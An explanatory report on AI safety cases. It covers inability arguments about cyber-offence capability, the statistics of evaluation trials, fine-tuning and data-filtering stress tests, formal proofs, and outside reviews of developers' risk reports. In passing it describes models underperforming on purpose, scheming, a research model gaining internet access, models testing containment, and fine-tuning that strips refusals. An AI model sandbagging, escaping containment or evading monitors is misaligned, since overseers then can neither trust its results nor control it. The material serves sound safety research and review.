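1. The objective is that the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't attach a number to this, because they think nobody can yet reliably turn test scores into a probability of harm.
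2. A risk model names an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a technical person who is not a security expert uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The danger is that the AI raises this person to the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity. The developer starts with the easiest ways of causing harm, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
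3. Nobody can let a model attack a real power station, so testers use proxy tasks. The usual kind is a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, in which testers hide a random string in a vulnerable system and the model has to break in and read it. The template has one set of challenges for finding flaws and another for exploiting them.
4. People with different levels of skill try the same challenges without the AI, which gives the thresholds. If apprentices solve 30% of them, for example, the non-experts must stay below 30% when they use the AI.
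5. Testers then try to get the best performance they can. They let people work with the model, and they also run it as an agent that works alone. For the most demanding standard, they improve the prompts and tools and fine-tune the model on separate practice tasks until further rounds bring little improvement.
6. If the scores are still below the threshold, the developer concludes that the model can't give this attacker significant help. Setting the threshold well below the dangerous level leaves a safety margin for methods the testers missed.

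Goemans and colleagues also list ways in which the argument could fail. A developer who wants to release a model has a reason to choose tasks that the model does badly on. Skills that the tests measure separately may be more dangerous together. A government might use a private collection of software flaws to fine-tune the model better than the developer could. The tests don't cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring to catch those after release. A model might also underperform on purpose, and the template's main check against this is to fine-tune the model on successful examples.

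The proxy tasks can be very far from the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a biological example. Testers can't directly test whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test about making a pathogen. The proxy for the flaw-finding claim is closer to the harm, because a model that solves a CTF challenge has found and used a flaw, even if the flaw is artificial.

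Clymer and colleagues want the safety margin to be large, since new software built around a model can make it more capable after release. GPT-2 is so weak that it has a large margin, but a model that scores 28% when the threshold is 30% has a small one.

### What a run of failures shows

If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that n trials all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is about 3/n, this chance is about 5%, because e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. So if all n trials fail, we can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which differs noticeably from 3/n when n is small.

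| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Attempts that give an attacker an even chance at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3 |
| 300 | 1% | 70 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 700 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 6,900 |

If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000). Even if a tester fails n times in a row, the success rate could still be high enough to give an attacker a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts. The tester therefore has to make far more attempts than the attacker will. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 10,000 attempts has at most a 1% chance of succeeding, the tester would need about three million attempts without a success.

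In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn this reasoning into a formal test. The developer chooses a safety threshold p₀ and tries to reject the hypothesis that the model's true success rate is p₀ or higher. They give exact versions of the test for any number of trials and successes. They also applied the test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had too few trials to support the policy claims that came with them. For example, 50 failures in a row can't show that the success rate is below 1%, because the upper bound on that rate is still about 6%.

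They also describe a sequential version, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. Suppose a developer wants to tell a success rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, with at most about a 5% chance of error either way. A fixed-size test needs 628 trials and allows up to two successes. In a sequential test, the developer calculates after every trial how many times more likely the results so far would be at 0.1% than at 1%, and stops when this ratio rises above 19 or falls below 1/19. With no successes, the test ends after 326 trials. If the true rate is 0.1%, it takes roughly 400 trials on average.

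A developer usually has to test for several abilities, and each test is another chance to wrongly conclude that an ability is absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide corrections for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of abilities. Testing for 20 abilities instead of one only doubles the number of trials needed to bound each rate at 1%, from about 300 to about 600.

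### Trials that aren't independent

The calculations above assume independent trials, but real evaluations often repeat the same tasks. Suppose 300 trials consist of ten attempts at each of 30 challenges. If the model would either always or never solve a given challenge, the nine extra attempts at each add no information, and the evaluation has only 30 independent trials. The upper bound on the share of such challenges the model can solve therefore rises from 1% to 9.5%.

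Trials can also share a cause of failure unrelated to the model's ability. If the model's terminal cuts off every command after a minute, an attack that needs a longer scan will fail every time. More trials would tighten the bound without making it more accurate.

The tasks in the test also differ from the tasks an attacker faces, and running more trials doesn't correct for this. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* explains that a model that gets 60% on a standard set of security questions will probably get about 60% on other questions from the same set. But attackers don't choose their targets from that set. They can look for the software the model is best at breaking into, and can change their approach after each failure.

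The success rate also depends on the elicitation method. A test with one set of prompts and tools establishes only form D of the claim, while a safety case needs form C, which also covers better methods within some budget. To get from D to C, a developer has to know how much the success rate would rise with better methods.

### How much prompts, tools and computation add

Goemans and colleagues say that tools such as a web browser, and software that lets a model work as an agent, can greatly improve the model's performance on a task.

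Extra computation can also help, especially on long tasks. AISI tests models on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks for the model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported results for attempts limited to 100 million tokens. Anthropic's model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and it was still getting further with more tokens when it reached the limit. AISI expected it to do better with a higher limit. An inability claim based on such a test would have to state the limit, and an attacker might be willing to pay for more tokens.

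### Fine-tuning as a stress test

Developers also use fine-tuning to look for abilities that prompts don't bring out. This is especially important for a model whose weights will be public, because anyone can then train it further.

OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialised data, and at least a million dollars to spend on computation. This attacker can't train a comparable model from scratch but can do a lot of extra training on this one. These assumptions specify the budget in form C fairly precisely. The researchers then took the attacker's role and trained the model with OpenAI's own methods of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

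Wallace and colleagues began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities. On one set of free-response questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After training on specialised biology data, with web browsing, it scored above the human expert baseline. A developer who had reported the zero as evidence of inability would have been wrong. The model still scored below experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had created training data for this skill.

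For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 CTF challenges, mostly from high-school and college competitions, and gave it a terminal and a web browser. They tested it on professional-level challenges left out of training and on five simulated networks. Training improved the professional score slightly, but within the margin of error. On the networks, the model never succeeded without hints, before or after training.

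None of the other methods they tried helped much:

- They fine-tuned the model on successful solutions by a stronger model, with no clear improvement.
- They had the model propose several next actions at each step and choose the best, which helped only slightly. No method in this group added more than four percentage points.
- They let it browse the web, but it didn't try to in 74% of attempts, and browsing produced useful information in only 4%.
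- They estimated what repeated attempts would achieve. The model would need about 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones.

Whether that last number is worrying depends on the attacker. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer can tolerate hundreds of failures, but someone attacking a live system will probably get caught long before the 367th attempt.

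Wallace and colleagues think the training helped little in cybersecurity because the model had never refused those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures also had little to do with security. It misjudged how long commands would take, made mistakes with its tools and gave up too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on this kind of work. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even robust fine-tuning did not bring the model to the company's High level of risk in biology or cybersecurity. At that level, a model would significantly increase existing ways of causing severe harm.

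This is much better evidence for the flaw-finding claim than a test of the released model would be, but it has limits. The training data contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools were basic, and other researchers have got better results by having one agent keep track of the attack and delegate parts of it to others. There were also only five simulated networks. If we treat them as a random sample of similar networks, five failures give an upper bound of 45% on the share the model could break into, no matter how often it tried each one. OpenAI's stronger model o3 also scored zero on them, so we can't tell from the result how far either model was from succeeding.

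### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biology that someone could misuse, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms, such as "pathogen", from a list. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to choose which flagged documents to put back for the last stage of training.

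To measure what the models knew, the researchers used multiple-choice questions on harmless facts related to biological weapons. A program that always picks the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, when guessing should give 25%, so the researchers removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test in which the model had to judge each answer separately and couldn't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test, and their performance in other subjects was unaffected.

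O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models substantially resisted this training, whereas methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such method, *circuit breaking*, which scrambles the network's internal activity on dangerous topics, stopped working even when the fine-tuning used ordinary Wikipedia articles.

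The attack's 305 million tokens were still only about one part in 1,800 of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing power. The benchmark questions and text they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous text might be even harder to assemble.

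A more basic weakness of filtering is that the model can still use information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well on questions they couldn't otherwise answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences they tried withstood fine-tuning together with a passage in the prompt. Form C therefore fails for these models if the budget allows both. This may not matter much in some cases, because an attacker who can find the right passage can also read it without the model.

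Filtering looks much less promising for the flaw-finding claim. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works better for precise facts found in a small share of the training documents than for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Finding flaws depends on many of the same skills as writing and debugging software. A developer could remove tutorials on hacking, but removing everything that helps a model understand how programs go wrong would probably ruin its ability to program.

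### Eight months of cyber tests

Even a careful negative result about the best available models can soon be out of date. According to AISI, no model could complete its expert-level capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. It was also the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It could not complete another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

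| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not completed | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Not completed | – |
| Mythos Preview, later test | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reported in December | – | – | Never solved |
| GPT-6 Astra, reported in December | – | – | Every completed run |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, reported in December | – | – | 12 of 12 |

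Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that no model had yet completed Cooling Tower. In a later round of testing, Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If AISI also made ten attempts in April, a change in the model or the test is a more likely explanation than bad luck, because a model with a 30% success rate would fail all ten only about 3% of the time. Either way, a safety case that relied on the April result would have been wrong about a model with the same name.

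AISI then built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network whose design had gone through a security review. In The Last Ones, the designers planted a chain of flaws for the model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has no planted route, so a model has to discover one that the designers didn't know about.

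Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected this range to last "for a lot longer". But on 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's record as 12 out of 12. The statistics used for failures also apply to successes, so this record shows with 95% confidence that the model's success rate on this range is at least 78%.

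These results don't show that the models could break into any company. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. But testing without safeguards is right for an inability claim, which is about what the model could do if someone removed them.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by another evaluator, Irregular, had reported that the model scored 100% on tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily conflict with AISI's finding, because AISI's network may have been easier to attack than those targets. Still, it would have been risky for a developer to summarize Irregular's result as "the model can't attack well-secured networks".

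By then OpenAI had stopped making the flaw-finding claim for its strongest models. Under its rules, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below this level, but before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said it "cannot rule out" that the new model had reached Critical.

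How long a negative result lasts depends on what the claim covers. Help Net Security reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that the length of software tasks AI can do has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, and AISI's estimates for cyber tasks are consistent with this. If that continues, a fourfold safety margin in task length would keep a claim about the best available models valid for a little over eight months. A claim about one fixed model should last longer, because only the elicitation methods can improve. The developer can repeat the test when better methods appear and withdraw the model if it shows the capability, but can't recall copies of weights that have been published.

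## Combining the evidence in a safety case and reviewing it

No single kind of evidence establishes the flaw-finding claim or the hidden-reasoning claim, so a developer has to combine several. They cover different things and go wrong in different ways:

| | Impossibility proof | Bounded verification | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Every setting of the weights in one architecture | One set of weights, on every input in a stated set | One model, on the tasks and with the methods that testers tried |
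| What it assumes | The theorem's conditions match the model, and any conjecture behind it is true | The property captures the harm, and the verifier has no serious bugs | The tasks resemble real attacks, the testers are about as skilled as the attackers, and the model isn't underperforming on purpose |
| Largest system so far | One attention layer with GPT-3's dimensions, on prompts with about 28,700 facts | An image classifier with 138 million weights, for small changes to a photo | The strongest models available |
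| How it fails | The model writes out its reasoning or uses a tool, or the hard inputs never come up in practice | An attacker uses an input outside the set, or causes harm that the property leaves out | Someone finds a better method, or picks targets that suit the model |
| How the failure shows | A reviewer can often find it by comparing the theorem with the model | Someone finds a harmful input outside the set, perhaps only after release | Someone succeeds later, possibly in a real attack |

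A careful reviewer can find a mismatch between a theorem and a model on paper, before the model is released. Elicitation is harder to review because a weak attempt to draw out an ability from a model that has it can give the same result as a thorough attempt on a model that lacks it. The reviewer therefore has to judge the effort as well as the score.

### The flaw-finding claim as a reviewer would see it

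OpenAI can't make this claim about its best models. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. Any safety case for Astra has to rely on safeguards instead.

Imagine a company that wants to make the claim about a much weaker model, a coding assistant without tools that it runs on its own servers. The main claim is that the assistant doesn't give non-experts significant help in finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software. The argument might look like this:

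| Step | What could support it |
|---|---|
| 1. Non-experts who attack widely used software are the attackers to worry about | Judgement |
| 2. An attacker gets at most 100 attempts at a target | Proof that the server program enforces the limit for each account; tests and judgement for stolen weights and people with several accounts |
| 3. The model on the server is the one the testers used | Comparing digital fingerprints of the two files, which is almost as good as a proof |
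| 4. The model solves less than 0.1% of challenges from a stated collection | Tests, with about 3,000 independent failures; the calculation that turns them into a bound is a proof |
| 5. Attackers within a stated budget can't get much more out of the model than the testers did | Tests and judgement |
| 6. A model that fails these challenges can't help much with real software | Judgement, and trials in which people attack realistic systems with the model's help |
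| 7. If steps 1 to 6 are true, so is the main claim | Proof, once someone has written the claims in formal logic |

The table includes no theorem about transformers because the assistant can write out its reasoning. A similar table for the hidden-reasoning claim would include one theorem, the upper bound on a model's depth. The claim that a harmful plan needs more depth than this bound would still depend on tests.

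The steps also depend on each other's numbers. At a success rate of 0.1%, someone with 100 attempts has up to a 9.5% chance of at least one success, so the reviewer has to decide whether that counts as significant help. Someone who opens ten accounts has up to a 63% chance, even though the server program still behaves exactly as proved.

A proof of one step may add little to the whole case. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of steps 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is 77%. A proof that made step 2 certain would raise this to 81%. If the reviewer is only 70% sure of step 6, the chance without the proof is 57%, and the company should probably work on step 6 first.

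Step 6 is easy to leave out, and a hurried reader can mistake a table of test scores for an argument about why the scores support a claim. The inability template by Goemans and colleagues includes the claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Feakins and colleagues object that the template presents evidence for this claim but doesn't argue, as it should, why the evidence supports it.

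### What a computer check of a proof establishes

Reviewers don't have to read every line of a long proof if it's written in *Lean*, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean's checker accepts a theorem only if each step follows by fixed rules, so it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a mathematician or an untrusted AI. But the checker can't verify that the formal statement means what its author intended.

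A developer might want to prove that a filter blocks every prompt in a set X. X should contain prompts that are suspiciously short or long, but the developer writes "fewer than 5 tokens *and* more than 10,000 tokens". No prompt meets both conditions, so X is empty. The claim that the filter blocks every prompt in X is then true even if the filter never blocks anything, and Lean would accept the proof.

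AI systems now often write both a proof in ordinary mathematical language and its translation into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the two can differ. In one test, they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but their proof used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so it would have misled anyone who took it as confirmation of the original argument.

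They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written paper limits the size of a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of the input. The closest Lean version needs five, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere, the Lean proof proves a different bound with a different argument.

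Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue only that the Lean check doesn't cover the written lemmas.

A safety case could easily rely on a part that Lean hasn't checked, such as the explicit count of multiplications in OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result applies to methods that must work in every case. People can still translate a particular theorem correctly, and a reviewer needs only a few definitions and one statement to be translated accurately.

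Formal proofs can also bring out details that a written proof skips. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) discusses a classic argument about randomised algorithms that needs nᵏ/2ⁿ to be less than 1, where n is the length of the input. With k = 3, this fails for lengths from 2 to 9, so a Lean proof has to treat short inputs separately, though people usually ignore them on paper. Spelling out such cases would help a reviewer determine whether a bound applies to a real prompt.

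Formalising a proof takes a lot of extra work on steps that seem obvious. In the same argument, for example, one step is to show that an algorithm can compare two strings bit by bit in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow didn't mention this step when he presented the proof on paper, and he calls it very complicated to formalise. OpenAI has since released a Lean proof of a much harder result about complexity classes, so the extra work may soon matter less.

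*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) is a good model for checking the translation of results into formal statements. It describes two separately coordinated efforts to formalise its results. The Lean proofs cover all 64 numbered statements, with no gaps and no extra axioms. AI systems then compared the definitions, assumptions and conclusions in the formal statements with those in the paper. Two AI systems might misread a definition in the same way, so for a safety case, someone who knows what the claim is for should also read the final statement and every definition it uses.

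Lean could also have a bug. Gasarch thinks it has a good track record but predicts that people will find and fix some bugs in it. A developer can reduce this risk by running the proof through a second, independently written checker.

### Correct statements about the wrong system

A formal statement can match its author's intention and still leave out something that matters. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to look for bugs in the landing software of the Perseverance Mars rover. Their guarantee covered the software's internal logic, and it would have remained true even if a short circuit had disabled the computer and the rover had crashed.

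In the coding assistant example, a proof about the server program assumes that requests go through that program. It doesn't cover an employee who copies the weights, or a second server that engineers set up for testing and forgot about. Checking the proof won't reveal these omissions, so a reviewer has to compare its assumptions with the actual system, preferably with help from someone who runs it.

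Another problem is that a proof covers only the weights it was written for, and those weights may later change. Companies update their models, and they often store the weights at lower precision to save money. For example, suppose a threshold gate has weights 0.52 and 0.47 and outputs 1 only when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches 1. If its inputs are 0 or 1, the sum is at most 0.99, so we can prove that the gate never outputs 1. But if we round both weights to 0.5, the gate outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

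A developer can guard against this by publishing a digital fingerprint of the weights with the proof and redoing the proof after every change. People who use the model over the internet still can't see which weights are on the server. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that an outsider needs good reason to trust that a proof "actually pertains to the system in question". Zero-knowledge proofs are one possible solution. They let a company prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, but researchers would have to adapt them to much larger systems.

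### Proving that an output is safe

Instead of proving that a model can't do something, we could require a proof that each of its outputs or actions is safe. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed this in 2023, with hardware that refuses to run anything without a valid proof. David Dalrymple and co-authors set out a general version in 2024. It has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
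- a *specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which checks a proof that an action meets the specification according to the world model

For example, an AI might control the charging of a large battery that is at 30 °C and must stay below 45 °C. According to the world model, each kilowatt warms the battery by at most 0.03 °C per minute. If the AI proposes charging at 40 kW for ten minutes, the temperature rises by at most 12 °C, to 42 °C, so the verifier accepts the plan. At 60 kW for the same time, the temperature could reach 48 °C, so the verifier rejects the plan.

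The verifier only has to multiply and add, however complicated the AI is. Nobody has to understand the network or trust its motives. Clymer and colleagues would call this a control argument, since the AI may be able to overheat the battery but the verifier stops it from doing so.

Critics object that such proofs are about a model of the world, which may differ from the world itself. If a machine next to the battery warms it by another 5 °C, the approved plan takes it to 47 °C. An engineer can measure this and correct the model, but doing the same for the dangers people worry about most would be far harder. To prove that a new virus is harmless, we might have to simulate its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. The critics add that we would need detailed measurements of the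 body at the start, and that someone would have to inspect each physical machine to make sure it matches its proof.

Supporters reply that many useful specifications are much narrower. A DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it never makes any sequence on a list of known pathogens. The proof wouldn't require a model of the human body, though it also wouldn't protect against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

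They also say that the AI should write a program or a simple controller, together with a proof that it meets the safety requirements, instead of people trying to prove things about a huge network. If the AI can't do this, they say, nobody should use it for that task in a dangerous setting. A common objection is that a company applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would fall far behind its competitors. That seems right for a general chatbot, whose users want answers to questions that no one can formalise. The objection is weaker for a power grid or an aircraft, where operators already accept high costs for safety.

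People also disagree about how much AI will help. The critics expected it to get better at finding proofs long before it could build accurate models of biology or society. Results from 2026 fit this prediction so far. AI systems have proved famous theorems, but mathematicians had already stated those theorems exactly.

For the flaw-finding claim, this approach would need a specification of answers that don't help an attacker, which nobody has. It works better when applied to the software that attackers target. If that software comes with a proof that it has no flaws of a certain kind, it matters less whether a model can find such flaws.

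### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, now largely favours this use of proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in the physical world under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", systems that check its outputs in the way Dalrymple and his co-authors proposed.

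Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that he had cancelled the search for a team to develop specialised AI for writing the models and proofs. He expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway, and thought ARIA probably wouldn't have found a suitable team.

Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. In the revised plan of May 2026, she writes that ARIA has moved the £18 million for specialised AI into tools for formal modelling and verification, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. A gatekeeper is also little use if attackers can run a similar model without one, and ARIA says that fast progress has disproved its assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

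The programme now aims to let large groups of AI agents produce verified software and hardware, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's example was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet. HACMS, a US military research programme, set some precedent about a decade ago by showing that verification could make software considerably more secure.

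Even if this works, people will still have to check what the AI agents have proved. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions. A firewall could meet its specification and still let in an attack that the specification doesn't mention. Part of the programme therefore develops ways to show people edge cases and hidden assumptions.

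### What developers and reviewers do now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains one of the most detailed public arguments of this kind. Its section on misalignment covers the danger that Anthropic's models might pursue harmful goals of their own. The argument combines three of the four types that Clymer and colleagues describe:

- *Inability*: the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to cause harm without anyone noticing.
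- *Trustworthiness*: severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic hasn't detected is very unlikely.
- *Control*: if a model did have such misalignment, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

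So the conclusion depended mostly on an inability argument, and the evidence for inability was getting weaker. In June, METR (2026) had tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not use these tasks to set an upper bound on its abilities. Based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Automating research is a different ability from causing harm covertly, but running out of hard tasks is likely to affect tests of both.

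The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers say they didn't change any conclusions.

METR got much more access for a later assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models had posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so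 outside readers know what kinds of evidence are missing. They still have to trust METR's reading of that evidence, and METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI has started using the term "safety case" for its own work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

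OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. Much of the evidence it describes is about control. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, the strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Engineers could test a claim like the 35-second limit directly, and might be able to prove parts of it, because it concerns ordinary software rather than what a network has learned.

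OpenAI is also letting outsiders work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors and sets rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This should help the assessors check claims about monitoring and training that outsiders can't verify from a published report.

### Will companies make high-assurance safety cases?

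These documents are far from a *high-assurance* safety case, which would show that the risk is very low and let others audit the argument. One possible standard is a total risk of existential catastrophe below 0.25% over a company's lifetime. There is a strong argument that companies are unlikely to meet such a standard for AI that outperforms top human experts, at least if they build it within a few years:

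1. The company would have to protect the weights against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Security at this level is very difficult and would slow the company's work.
2. It would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Even quite favourable evidence might only reduce the probability to about 3%, which is 12 times the limit.
3. Safeguards would have to make up the difference. Showing that they reduce the risk tenfold may be impossible without making the company uncompetitive.
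4. A company that couldn't make the case probably wouldn't stop. A pause might have to last for years while competitors carried on, and the company's leaders might believe that the world is safer with them in the lead.

The 3% is a guess, and others might put it much higher or lower. There is now some evidence for and against the fourth step. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, so a leading company will stop for a specific incident. But the pause ended on 1 October, and stopping for eleven days is little evidence that a company would stop for years.

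If a company will go ahead whatever its safety case concludes, the document may do more harm than good. Its writers will tend to collect evidence of safety, although evidence of danger might be more useful to governments and the public. Ryan Greenblatt thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues, who report this criticism, answer that a good safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks throughout development. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case written to approve a decision already made. A reviewer can look for signs of this, such as a case that includes no result that would have stopped the release.

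### Questions for a reviewer

- Which weights, inputs, tools and attackers does the claim cover, and how much can the attackers spend?
- If the case includes a proof, does the formal statement match the sentence in the safety case? Who checked this, apart from the people who wrote it?
- Does the theorem apply at this model's size and prompt length, and does it depend on any conjecture?
- Is the deployed system the one in the proof or the test, with the same weights, precision and tools?
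- How many independent attempts did the testers make, and how many could an attacker make?
- What did the developer withhold from outside reviewers, and could it have blocked their conclusions?
- Which step is most likely to be false, and how would anyone find out?
- What result would make the developer withdraw the model, and is that still possible after release?
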